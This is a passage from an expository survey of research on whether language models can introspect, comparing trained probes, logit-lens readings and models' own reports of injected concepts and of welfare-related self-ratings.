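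Training also teaches the model what the experimenter means by an injected thought. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to answer that they detected nothing when random vectors were injected. Their trained Gemma gave that answer for 94 percent of random vectors, although each one changed its activations. Ferrara taught his model to report random directions, and it reported all of them. The two trained models give opposite answers to similar events because, like probes, they learned from labels, and their labels differed.

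The trained skill was also narrow. Besides missing most vectors that pointed away from its training vectors, Gemma couldn't learn the task with early injections. When the researchers trained and tested it with injections a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection on every run, including all those with no injection.

Training Gemma to report injections also lowered its score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent, although a slightly weakened version of the training recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. Being able to report an injection may not help a model resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured a particular wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Gemma gave that answer 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent for the original. The difference is partly because untrained models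 more often produced garbled text under strong injections.

### Four possible outcomes

A researcher who tests a probe and a self-report on the same interventions can get four clear-cut outcomes. In the table, a probe succeeds if it beats probes trained on shuffled labels when tested on held-out data, and a report succeeds if it distinguishes altered runs from unaltered ones or locates the change better than chance.

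| | Report succeeds | Report fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | The alteration leaves a linearly readable trace, and the model can report it in this setting. The report may depend on a different trace, and the skill may not extend to other states. Example: OLMo 3 with injections at layer 0. | A readable trace existed, but the model didn't turn it into a correct answer to this question. It may still do so with another prompt, a graded answer or training. Example: Qwen2.5-7B in Ferrara's main experiment. |
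| Probe fails | The model used information that the probe missed, perhaps because it was nonlinear or at another position, or the visible text gave the answer away. A text-only observer can test the second explanation. | The result says little about introspection. The alteration may have left no trace, or the probe may have been unable to find it. |

Many results fall between these cases. OLMo scored 37.7 percent for injections at layer 6, which is well above chance. Its report therefore succeeds by the table's standard, even though the model was wrong on most trials. For such results, the two scores are more informative than the table cell they fall in.

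Where the probe does no better than chance, Ferrara's rules don't count a failed report as evidence about the model's ability to report.

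## Does an internal signal count as detection if the model does not report it?

A signal that never reaches the model's answer can show more than a trained probe does, but it is not a report. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, which shows how strongly the activation at each layer favours "yes" over "no" when a researcher asks the model whether it detects an injected concept. In several open models, injection raises "yes" relative to "no" in the middle or late layers, even when the model answers "no".

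### An injection that ends before the question

In Lindsey's experiment, the injection continued while the model wrote its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead stopped it before asking the question. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They compute vectors for nine concepts, including bread, love and death. For bread, they compare activations on prompts such as "Please talk about bread" and "Please talk about anything".
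2. They give Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a message that describes the experiment, followed by a fixed reply. While the model processes this text, they add the vector at layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers.
3. They remove the vector and add a second message, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message.
4. They start the model's answer with "The answer is" and read the probability that the next word is "yes", both at the output and, with the logit lens, at earlier layers.

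The injection can affect the answer only through the model's key-value cache. For every token it has processed, a transformer stores two vectors per attention layer, called a key and a value, which it uses to draw information from that position when processing later tokens. The cache from step 2 still carries the effects of the injection after the vector is removed. Someone who sees only the text can't tell whether there was an injection, because the text is identical either way.

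In runs with an injection, adding the informative document described earlier to the plain question raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, which is the often-quoted increase. Without an injection, adding the document raised it from 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

These are probabilities at the model's output, averaged over concepts and repeated versions of each vector. Reading them directly makes it possible to measure very small shifts, which could take tens of thousands of samples to detect from written answers. In a post on the LessWrong forum, the same team, writing as vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, argue that a shift too small to change the answer is still evidence of a process that responds to the injection.

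### A signal that rises late and then falls

The injection ends at layer 42, but the logit lens shows little difference between injected and clean runs until about layer 48. The gap is largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" on injected runs approaches 100 percent in the best conditions. It then drops sharply in the last two or three layers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the drop but do not test them. Training after the initial text-prediction stage may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. The text used in that initial stage may make such claims unlikely. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

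The drop may also have little to do with introspection. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens and found that models also suppress correct answers when they count the characters in words.

### Which concept was it?

To test whether the activations also carry the concept's identity, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for a number. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to say "bread" wouldn't by itself produce the right digit. They then measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the prediction:

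I = H(prediction) − H(prediction | injected concept)

With nine equally likely concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The highest value was 1.66 bits, from layer 62 and the best of 24 prompts. This is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three. With the standard description of the experiment, the value was 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the informative one.

Accuracy differed greatly between concepts. In the 1.66-bit condition, the reading was right for "programming" 99.9 percent of the time, for "death" 89 percent and for "truth" 86 percent, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". In the 1.05-bit condition, the reading favoured "programming" in 43 percent of cases whatever the concept, so its success on that concept is less impressive than it looks. The average probability on the right concept in that condition was about 30 percent, compared with 11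 percent for guessing.

The researchers also deleted the probability of the "no injection" answer and rescaled the other nine probabilities before computing the mutual information. If the model put 99 percent on "no injection" and split the remaining 1 percent correctly among the other answers, it would still get a high score. The score therefore measures how much the activations reveal about the concept, not whether the model detects an injection.

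This concept information also decreases in the last layers. If those layers only suppressed claims of detection, they would make "no injection" more likely without making the other nine options harder to tell apart. The decrease therefore suggests a broader change in how the last layers process the answer.

### Does the injection just favour "yes"?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model 34 unrelated questions during the same procedure. For questions with a clear answer, such as whether the Earth is a planet, the model's answer probabilities changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is a weak test because those probabilities start so close to 0 or 100 percent that even a large shift in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), barely changes them. An increase from 0.8 to 39.9 percent is a shift of 4.4 in log-odds, but the same shift would raise a probability of 0.001 percent to only 0.08 percent.

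Questions without a settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. They start at about 50 percent, where a shift of 4.4 in log-odds would take them to 99 percent, but they moved by at most 8 points. The questions that people often get wrong moved more than the question about injection in several conditions. With the informative document, however, the question about injection moved most, by 39.1 points.

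The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across 16 prompts, the random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. A general response to any disturbance therefore explains little of the effect in this model.

In some models, a general shift toward answering "yes" may fully explain why the model says "yes" more often when asked whether it detects a concept. This was the case in Llama-3.1-8B, where Hahami and colleagues found the same shift on unrelated questions. A rise in "yes" answers is evidence of detection only if similar questions don't show the same rise.

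The wording of the question also affects what a "yes" means. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got their highest balanced accuracy, 84 percent, by asking, after a passage of meaningless filler text, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". They acknowledge that the concept's direct effect could be enough to answer this question. If the concept of bread is unusually active, "yes" is correct even if nothing in the model represents the injection. Telling the model, wrongly, that they had changed its weights worked about as well as the accurate description, which suggests that the model couldn't identify the kind of intervention.

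### Larger models

The drop in the last layers also occurred in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which have 80 layers each. In both, the concept information peaked at layer 78, at only 0.92 bits in Llama and 1.19 bits in Qwen.

Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent with the informative document and up to 96.6 percent with another prompt. The same document lowered Llama's accuracy, largely because the false-positive rate rose to 97 percent. A prompt that helps one model report a hidden signal can therefore lead another to report injections that never happened.

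When Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied an injection, their ratio of "yes" to "no" was still raised, but it also fell in the late layers. The size of the increase is unclear, because *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* gives a factor of 10 to 1,000 in its main text but a million to a trillion in an appendix.

### Closer to a report than a trained probe

The logit lens uses the model's own output weights, so the experimenter doesn't have to train it to recognize injections, as they would a probe. Rubin and colleagues could train a probe to locate injections in networks with random weights, but the logit lens score for "yes" is meaningless in those networks because the output layer is random too.

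The logit-lens reading also depends on the question, because the scores for "yes" and "no" come from the position where the model is about to answer. It therefore makes sense to compare the scores for the injection question with those for control questions. This comparison doesn't suit a bread probe, which doesn't score answers and is meant to give the same result whether the user asks about injected thoughts or the weather.

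A reading from an intermediate layer isn't a report by the model, because the experimenter chooses the layer. Applying the output layer at layer 60 of a 64-layer model shows what the model would answer without its last four layers. Those layers are as much a part of the model as the first 60, and there is no reason to treat the answer at layer 60 as the model's true answer. Choosing the layer with the largest gap between runs with and without the injected concept also tends to overstate the effect, as it does with a probe.

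The logit lens can also be noisy in early layers, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Noise is less of a concern at layer 60 of 64, but a high score for "yes" there could still reflect a partial result that the remaining layers would normally correct.

### A concept can persist without being recognised

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald accept that the cache retains information about the injected concept after the injection stops, but they object to treating that information as introspection. They point out that the effects of steering may persist "without being meta-cognitively recognized".

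For example, suppose traces of a "love" vector remain in the cache. When the model reads the list, these traces could make the entry "love" attract more attention and raise the score of its number. The model would then choose correctly without representing that anyone had injected a concept. Researchers could test this by asking the model to pick any item from the same list for an unrelated reason. If it still chose "love", its choice would reflect the lingering concept rather than an answer to the question about injection.

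Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their shuffled list rules out a simple preference for the concept word, but not the possibility that the concept itself persists. They also note that concept information was highest under prompts where detection was at chance. They claim only that the model's responses and activations carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one, and say they haven't established that the model monitors its own states.

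Prompts with more concept information also make the model more likely to say "yes" on injected runs (a correlation of 0.68 across the 24 prompts), which might suggest a shared mechanism. But this measure doesn't count false positives, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" on every run would score highly. The two larger models showed no significant correlation.

### How training affects what reaches the answer

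Logit-lens readings don't show what prevents a signal from reaching the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studied this in Gemma-3-27B by changing internal features and observing the model's reports. Some features, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, and these features suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes".

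When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their values from clean runs, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, but the forced identification rate fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. The model therefore kept most of its ability to name the concept while losing most of its detection reports. When they instead copied gate values from injected runs into clean runs, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1 percent of the time, although no concept had been injected.

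*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar separation in three smaller models that were asked to name the position of an injection or answer "none". In each model, it identified 32 attention heads, about 3 to 4 percent of the total, that influence whether the model names any position. Resetting these heads to their values from a clean run made "none" more common, even when other heads still supplied the location.

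Gemma's gates seem to develop largely during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The pattern is much weaker in the version before that training, which claimed detections about as often on clean runs as on injected ones. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo themselves on pairs of better and worse answers, it again claimed detections more often on injected runs than on clean ones, by 14.4 percentage points. When they trained it on only the better answers, it claimed detections less often on injected runs than on clean ones, by 13.5 points.

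But this later training can also suppress correct reports. Removing Gemma's refusal direction greatly raised its detection rate, although some or all of that gain may come from a greater tendency to say "yes". In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations on every run. This raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 new concepts, with no false positives.

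This vector is the same on injected and clean runs, so it can't contain information about whether an injection took place. That information has to come from the rest of the network, which supports the researchers' view that the model had an unused capacity to report injections. But they trained the vector on 400 concepts with the correct answers, and the vector may have changed how later layers use the signal. Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity.

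These results also complicate the idea that the last layers hide a correct answer, because the default "no" prevents false alarms as well as causing missed injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the gates a plausible counterpart to the late drop in Qwen, the model they studied, but haven't tested whether similar features cause it. The locations don't match closely, since the most influential gate in Gemma is at layer 45 of 62, whereas the drop in Qwen comes in the last two or three layers.

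### From information to report

The readings support claims of different strength:

| Reading | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Rubin and colleagues locate the altered sentence | Information is present |
| Choice of concept at an intermediate layer | Up to 1.66 of 3.17 bits in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Information is present and favours the right option |
| "Yes" against "no" at an intermediate layer | The gap around layers 58 to 62 | The computation so far favours "yes" |
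| Probability of "yes" at the output | 39.9 percent with an injection, 0.8 percent without | The model is disposed to answer "yes" |
| The answer itself | About 20 percent of injections in Lindsey's best models | The model reports the injection |

A disposition is closer to a report than a reading from an intermediate layer is, because it reflects the model's whole computation. If the software picks words in proportion to their probabilities, a probability of 39.9 percent means the model will say "yes" about four times in ten. If the software always picks the most probable word, the same model may never say "yes". An intermediate reading has no such fixed relation to what a user sees.

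vgel and colleagues suggest that Lindsey's 20 percent may be a lower bound on the introspective signal inside Claude. That is plausible, given how much the signal drops before the output in three open models, but testing it would require access to Claude's activations. Even if the internal signal turned out to be much stronger, 20 percent would remain the rate at which the model told anyone about it under the conditions Lindsey tested.

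## Can a probe serve as the standard for checking a self-report?

Some researchers use a probe to measure a state inside a model and then check whether the model's own answer agrees with the measurement. This is useful when nobody has injected a concept into the model. If the model says it is happy, for example, the experimenter doesn't know the right answer in advance, so the probe's reading has to serve as the right answer.

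Using a probe to check a self-report doesn't credit the model with the probe's success. Suppose a bread probe sorts 100 texts into two equal groups, and the model has to report which group each text is in. A model that guesses will get about 50 right, however accurate the probe is. The risks are that the probe measures the wrong thing, or that the model can work out the groups without access to its activations.

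### Predicting labels made from activations

In human neurofeedback, researchers might record a person's brain activity while she looks at pictures of spiders, convert the recording into a single fear score, and show her the score so that she can learn to lower it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this procedure to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

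They took 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour from a dataset called ETHICS. They used half of them to train a logistic-regression probe for morality at each layer, and kept the other half for the experiment. For each sentence, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens to get h̄ and computed a label:

label = 1 if w·h̄ > θ, otherwise 0

Here w is the list of probe weights and θ is the median value, which makes the two labels equally common. The label depends on the activation, so it can differ from the dataset's moral judgement of the sentence.

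The prompt described each score as "the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence". It then listed sentences with their labels, followed by a new sentence whose label the model had to predict.

Ji-An and colleagues repeated the task with principal components in place of the probe's direction. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Most of these directions had little overlap with the morality probe and no obvious meaning.

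Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels more accurately when given more examples. It did best on the morality probe's labels, and better on labels from early principal components than on those from late ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor some of their activations, within a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the activations. But they don't claim the task reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

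A logistic-regression classifier trained on the activations to predict the same labels did much better than the models. This is unsurprising, because each label is a threshold on a weighted sum, which is the kind of rule that logistic regression finds.

### Could the text alone give the answer?

Two sentences in ETHICS are identical except that one describes telling a crying baby "I loved her" and the other "I hated her". After seeing a few labelled examples, a model could guess that 1 means "acceptable" and judge each new sentence as any reader would. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with two controls.

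In the first, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, then used this probe to produce the labels the model had to predict. A probe trained on shuffled labels still defines a direction, and every sentence has a position along it. A model that could read its activations could in principle learn to predict that position, but judging morality would no longer help. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell from well above chance to nearly the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

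An arbitrary direction might be harder to learn. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and the prompt contained fewer than 500 examples, so many different directions would fit the examples equally well. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a Qwen model that accepts much longer prompts, so they could supply enough examples, and got the same result.

The control still doesn't show that models lack access to their activations. Activations may vary little along the arbitrary direction, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models report such directions poorly. But the control removes the main reason for thinking that models needed this access to succeed on the original labels.

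For the second control, which dealt with the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the average of each sentence's input embeddings, from before the model's first layer. With 100 to 400 training sentences, these probes predicted the labels at least as well as the models did with the same number of examples. So even a direction with no obvious meaning can correlate with some simple property of the words.

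With ordinary text, anyone with a copy of the model could get the label by running it and applying the same probe. The second control is informative because an input-only probe takes much less computation than running the model. Singh and colleagues regard their results as further cases that fail Song and colleagues' requirement that introspection be more reliable than any method that takes as little computation.

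They found the same problem in a task from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). The task involves conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt tells it. A typical prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked, although the correct answer is Paris. To measure how strongly each answer is active, the researchers copy activations from the model's response into a second prompt and check whether the resulting text mentions Paris or London. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of activations, across layers and generated tokens, for which it appears in that text. This measure is used in place of a linear probe. The researchers sorted the values into three groups and asked the model to predict the group from 30 examples.

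Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings of just two names from each case, without the false claim or the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reader | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Probe on the subject and the false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
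| Probe on the true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The table shows that two names are enough to reach the models' accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes rely on simple properties, such as how often a name occurs in training text. The table doesn't show that the probes learn faster or better, because they had 450 training cases and the models had only 30.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tried to rule out surface patterns by intervening on the activations. When they injected a vector for the false answer, the model reported higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the true one. Singh and colleagues reply that a model guessing from the names would do the same, because the injection changes its representation of a name. The intervention shows that the report depends on the altered representation, but not that it depends on the conflict between the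 two beliefs. Singh and colleagues don't claim that every version of such a task must fail.

### Can a model change the probe's reading?

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. After showing the labelled examples, they told the model to imitate one of the labels, either by writing a new sentence or while processing one they supplied. The probe's reading moved in the requested direction in both cases, but much less with a supplied sentence.

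*In-Context Neurofeedback*, from September 2026, gives a simpler explanation for these results. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, a model can raise the probe's reading by writing about a kind act. Researchers can supply the sentence themselves, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still be preparing a kind sentence of its own when they overwrite its words.

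The paper therefore requires "strict privileged access" to whatever the model has to control, so that nobody could reliably work it out from the text alone. The researchers told each model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without explaining how they calculated it. After each repetition, a probe on the activations gave a probability p, for example that the sentence was positive. The model then saw one of three scores:

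- 100p, rounded down, which rewards a higher reading
- 100 minus that number, which rewards a lower reading
- a random number from 0 to 100.

Each session had 50 turns. Although the sentence stayed the same, its activations could change through attention to earlier turns.

The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models with probes for sentiment, morality and truth. For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe's reading rose over the session under all three scores, even when a rise lowered the score. With only the first score, the researchers could have mistaken this drift for control. Instead, they compared the first two scores on both the probe's reading and the model's own classification of the sentence. They found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, of which 24 involved sentiment and only 8 truth. All the effects were small, and the differences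 in the probe's reading were less than half a standard deviation.

Forty-five significant results are too many to be due to chance alone, but they may not all reflect control. If p starts at 0.7, the model receives scores near 70 under the first rule and near 30 under the second. A series of high scores might make its activations more positive simply because high scores are good news. This is only a possible explanation, but it would fit the concentration of significant results in sentiment.

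The probes were right on 73.1 percent of test examples on average, which makes it less certain that a change in the score means a change in sentiment, morality or truth. The feedback was still reliable, because the score is always a fixed function of the activations. The researchers also point out that failure on their task doesn't prove that models lack this kind of control.

Lindsey measured control without giving feedback. He told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He computed the cosine similarity between the activations on the sentence's tokens and the concept vector for that word, with the vectors for other words as a baseline.

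In every model, the similarity was higher when Lindsey told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to, though it was usually above the baseline even then. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. The difference was much smaller or absent between statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and their negatives, so positive wording near the word doesn't explain the result. The similarity fell back to the baseline by the final layer in Claude Opus 4.1 but not in the Claude 3 models, where Lindsey interprets the remaining similarity as an impulse to say the word.

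Here Lindsey uses the concept vector to check whether the model followed an instruction, so there is no self-report to verify. The word is in the prompt, so anyone who read it could predict which concept would be active. Lindsey says this ability may not require introspective awareness. He also concedes that the model may just be preparing to write about the word, as in the experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, although he told it to write only the sentence.

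Asking the model afterwards whether it had been thinking about aquariums wouldn't help, because it could answer from the instruction. But the measured similarity varied considerably between sentences and words even when the instruction was the same, so a researcher could ask the model on which trials it had thought about the word most and compare its answers with the measurements.

### Ratings of happiness, interest and focus

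Some developers ask models to rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale as part of welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with linear probes in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns with another model that played the user. After every reply, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and asked the model in it how happy it was "right now", from 0 to 9. They asked separately how interested, focused and impulsive it was. If p(i) is the probability that the model answers with the digit i, then

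rating = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

This gives graded values such as 5.29, which carry more information than a single digit.

To build the happiness probe, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be happy and the other to be sad. They subtracted the average activations under one prompt from those under the other, then divided each number by its variance so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate. They built the other three probes the same way.

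They then validated the probes without using any ratings. In one test, they steered the model in both directions along a probe and had a second model judge which reply better expressed the concept. It chose correctly in 63 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and concept. In the other test, they told the model to reply, for example, as happily or as sadly as possible, and removed the instruction before reading the probe. The probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

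The table shows how closely the ratings followed the probes at different points. Each number is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in the probe's score. Each range spans the averages for the four concepts.

| Where the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Average over the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
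| Start of that reply | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Start of the next reply, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |

The ratings barely followed the model's state before the question. Even where this association was positive and significant, probe scores from before the question explained only 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6 percent for scores from after it. Over the ten turns, the ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe scores fell.

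The question itself changed the probe's score, typically by 3.1 standard deviations. The researchers measured this by comparing the start of the answer with the start of the next ordinary reply, which is the same position after a different user message. Asking about the length of the previous reply had an equally large effect, so questions that aren't about feelings can also change the score. Part of the change may be because the model is about to write a digit.

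The order of the scores changed too. A constant shift alone would be harmless, because happier moments would still get higher scores. The scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies typically correlated at 0.50, but the score at the start of the answer to the rating question typically correlated at only 0.12 with the score at the start of the next ordinary reply.

Martorell and Bianchi warn that the stronger association after the question may be misleading. The probe's reading and the rating come from the same computation, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. They note that Anthropic had also compared its models' sentiment ratings with emotion probes, but read the probes only after the question, and found at most moderate correlations.

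Steering showed that the ratings depend to some extent on these directions. Pushing the activations along a concept's probe direction changed the rating for that concept in the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also tried 20 random directions of the same length, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than all of them in only four of eight cases.

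The ratings also weren't specific to the concept in the question. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations, while picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. A more sensitive test, based on the size of the associations, showed a slightly stronger link between ratings and their own probes than chance would predict. The models' ratings of their own states were also associated with their ratings of the user almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant", which is the model itself.

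It is hard to say how much of this is due to the ratings. The four probes were only partly similar to one another, and that similarity explained little of the confusion between concepts. But both validation tests changed the concept the probe was meant to measure, so they show that the happiness probe responds to happiness but don't show whether it also responds to interest. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure something closer to the emotion expressed in the text than to a separate internal state. Even so, a rating that doesn't follow the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure of how the model was doing at that point. Larger models did no better on this, although the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

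### What makes a probe a fair standard

A probe needs validation on data that the researchers didn't use to build it, because its mistakes can be mistaken for the model's. If a probe identifies a two-valued state correctly 80 percent of the time, a model that always reports the state correctly will agree with it only 80 percent of the time. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the probe's, the two will agree in 74 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Agreement can also overstate the model's accuracy. If the model and the probe both rely on the same misleading word in the text, they could agree every time and both be wrong in 20 percent of cases.

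Ji-An and colleagues avoid such errors by defining the state as the activation's position along a direction. But when a model predicts this position correctly, its report is accurate about the direction, which may or may not represent morality.

The probe also has to respond only to its own concept. Researchers can check this by making a model's replies happier without making them more interested, and vice versa. They can then compare each rating with all the probes, as Martorell and Bianchi did. Without that comparison, a happiness rating could be associated with a happiness probe only because both reflect a general impression of how well the conversation is going.

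If a simple classifier can predict the probe's reading from the text, agreement between the probe and the model's self-report isn't evidence of privileged access. Researchers can require the model to outperform such a classifier, or they can keep the text the same and change the activations, as in concept injection. Because the experimenter chooses the concept to inject, injection studies don't need a probe to supply the right answer.

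Finally, the probe's reading must come from the time the report describes. If the question is about the model's last reply, the probe should read the activations during that reply, before the model has seen the question. Martorell and Bianchi asked models how they had felt "while writing" their last response, which a model could in principle answer by using attention to draw on its earlier activations. They found no strong evidence that the models did so when rating themselves.

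Even if a report agreed with a probe under all these conditions, that would not show how the model produced it. Singh and colleagues suggest testing whether the internal signal behind a report also affects the model in other ways that would make sense if the signal carried information about the model's own processing, such as making the model hedge an answer when something has gone wrong.
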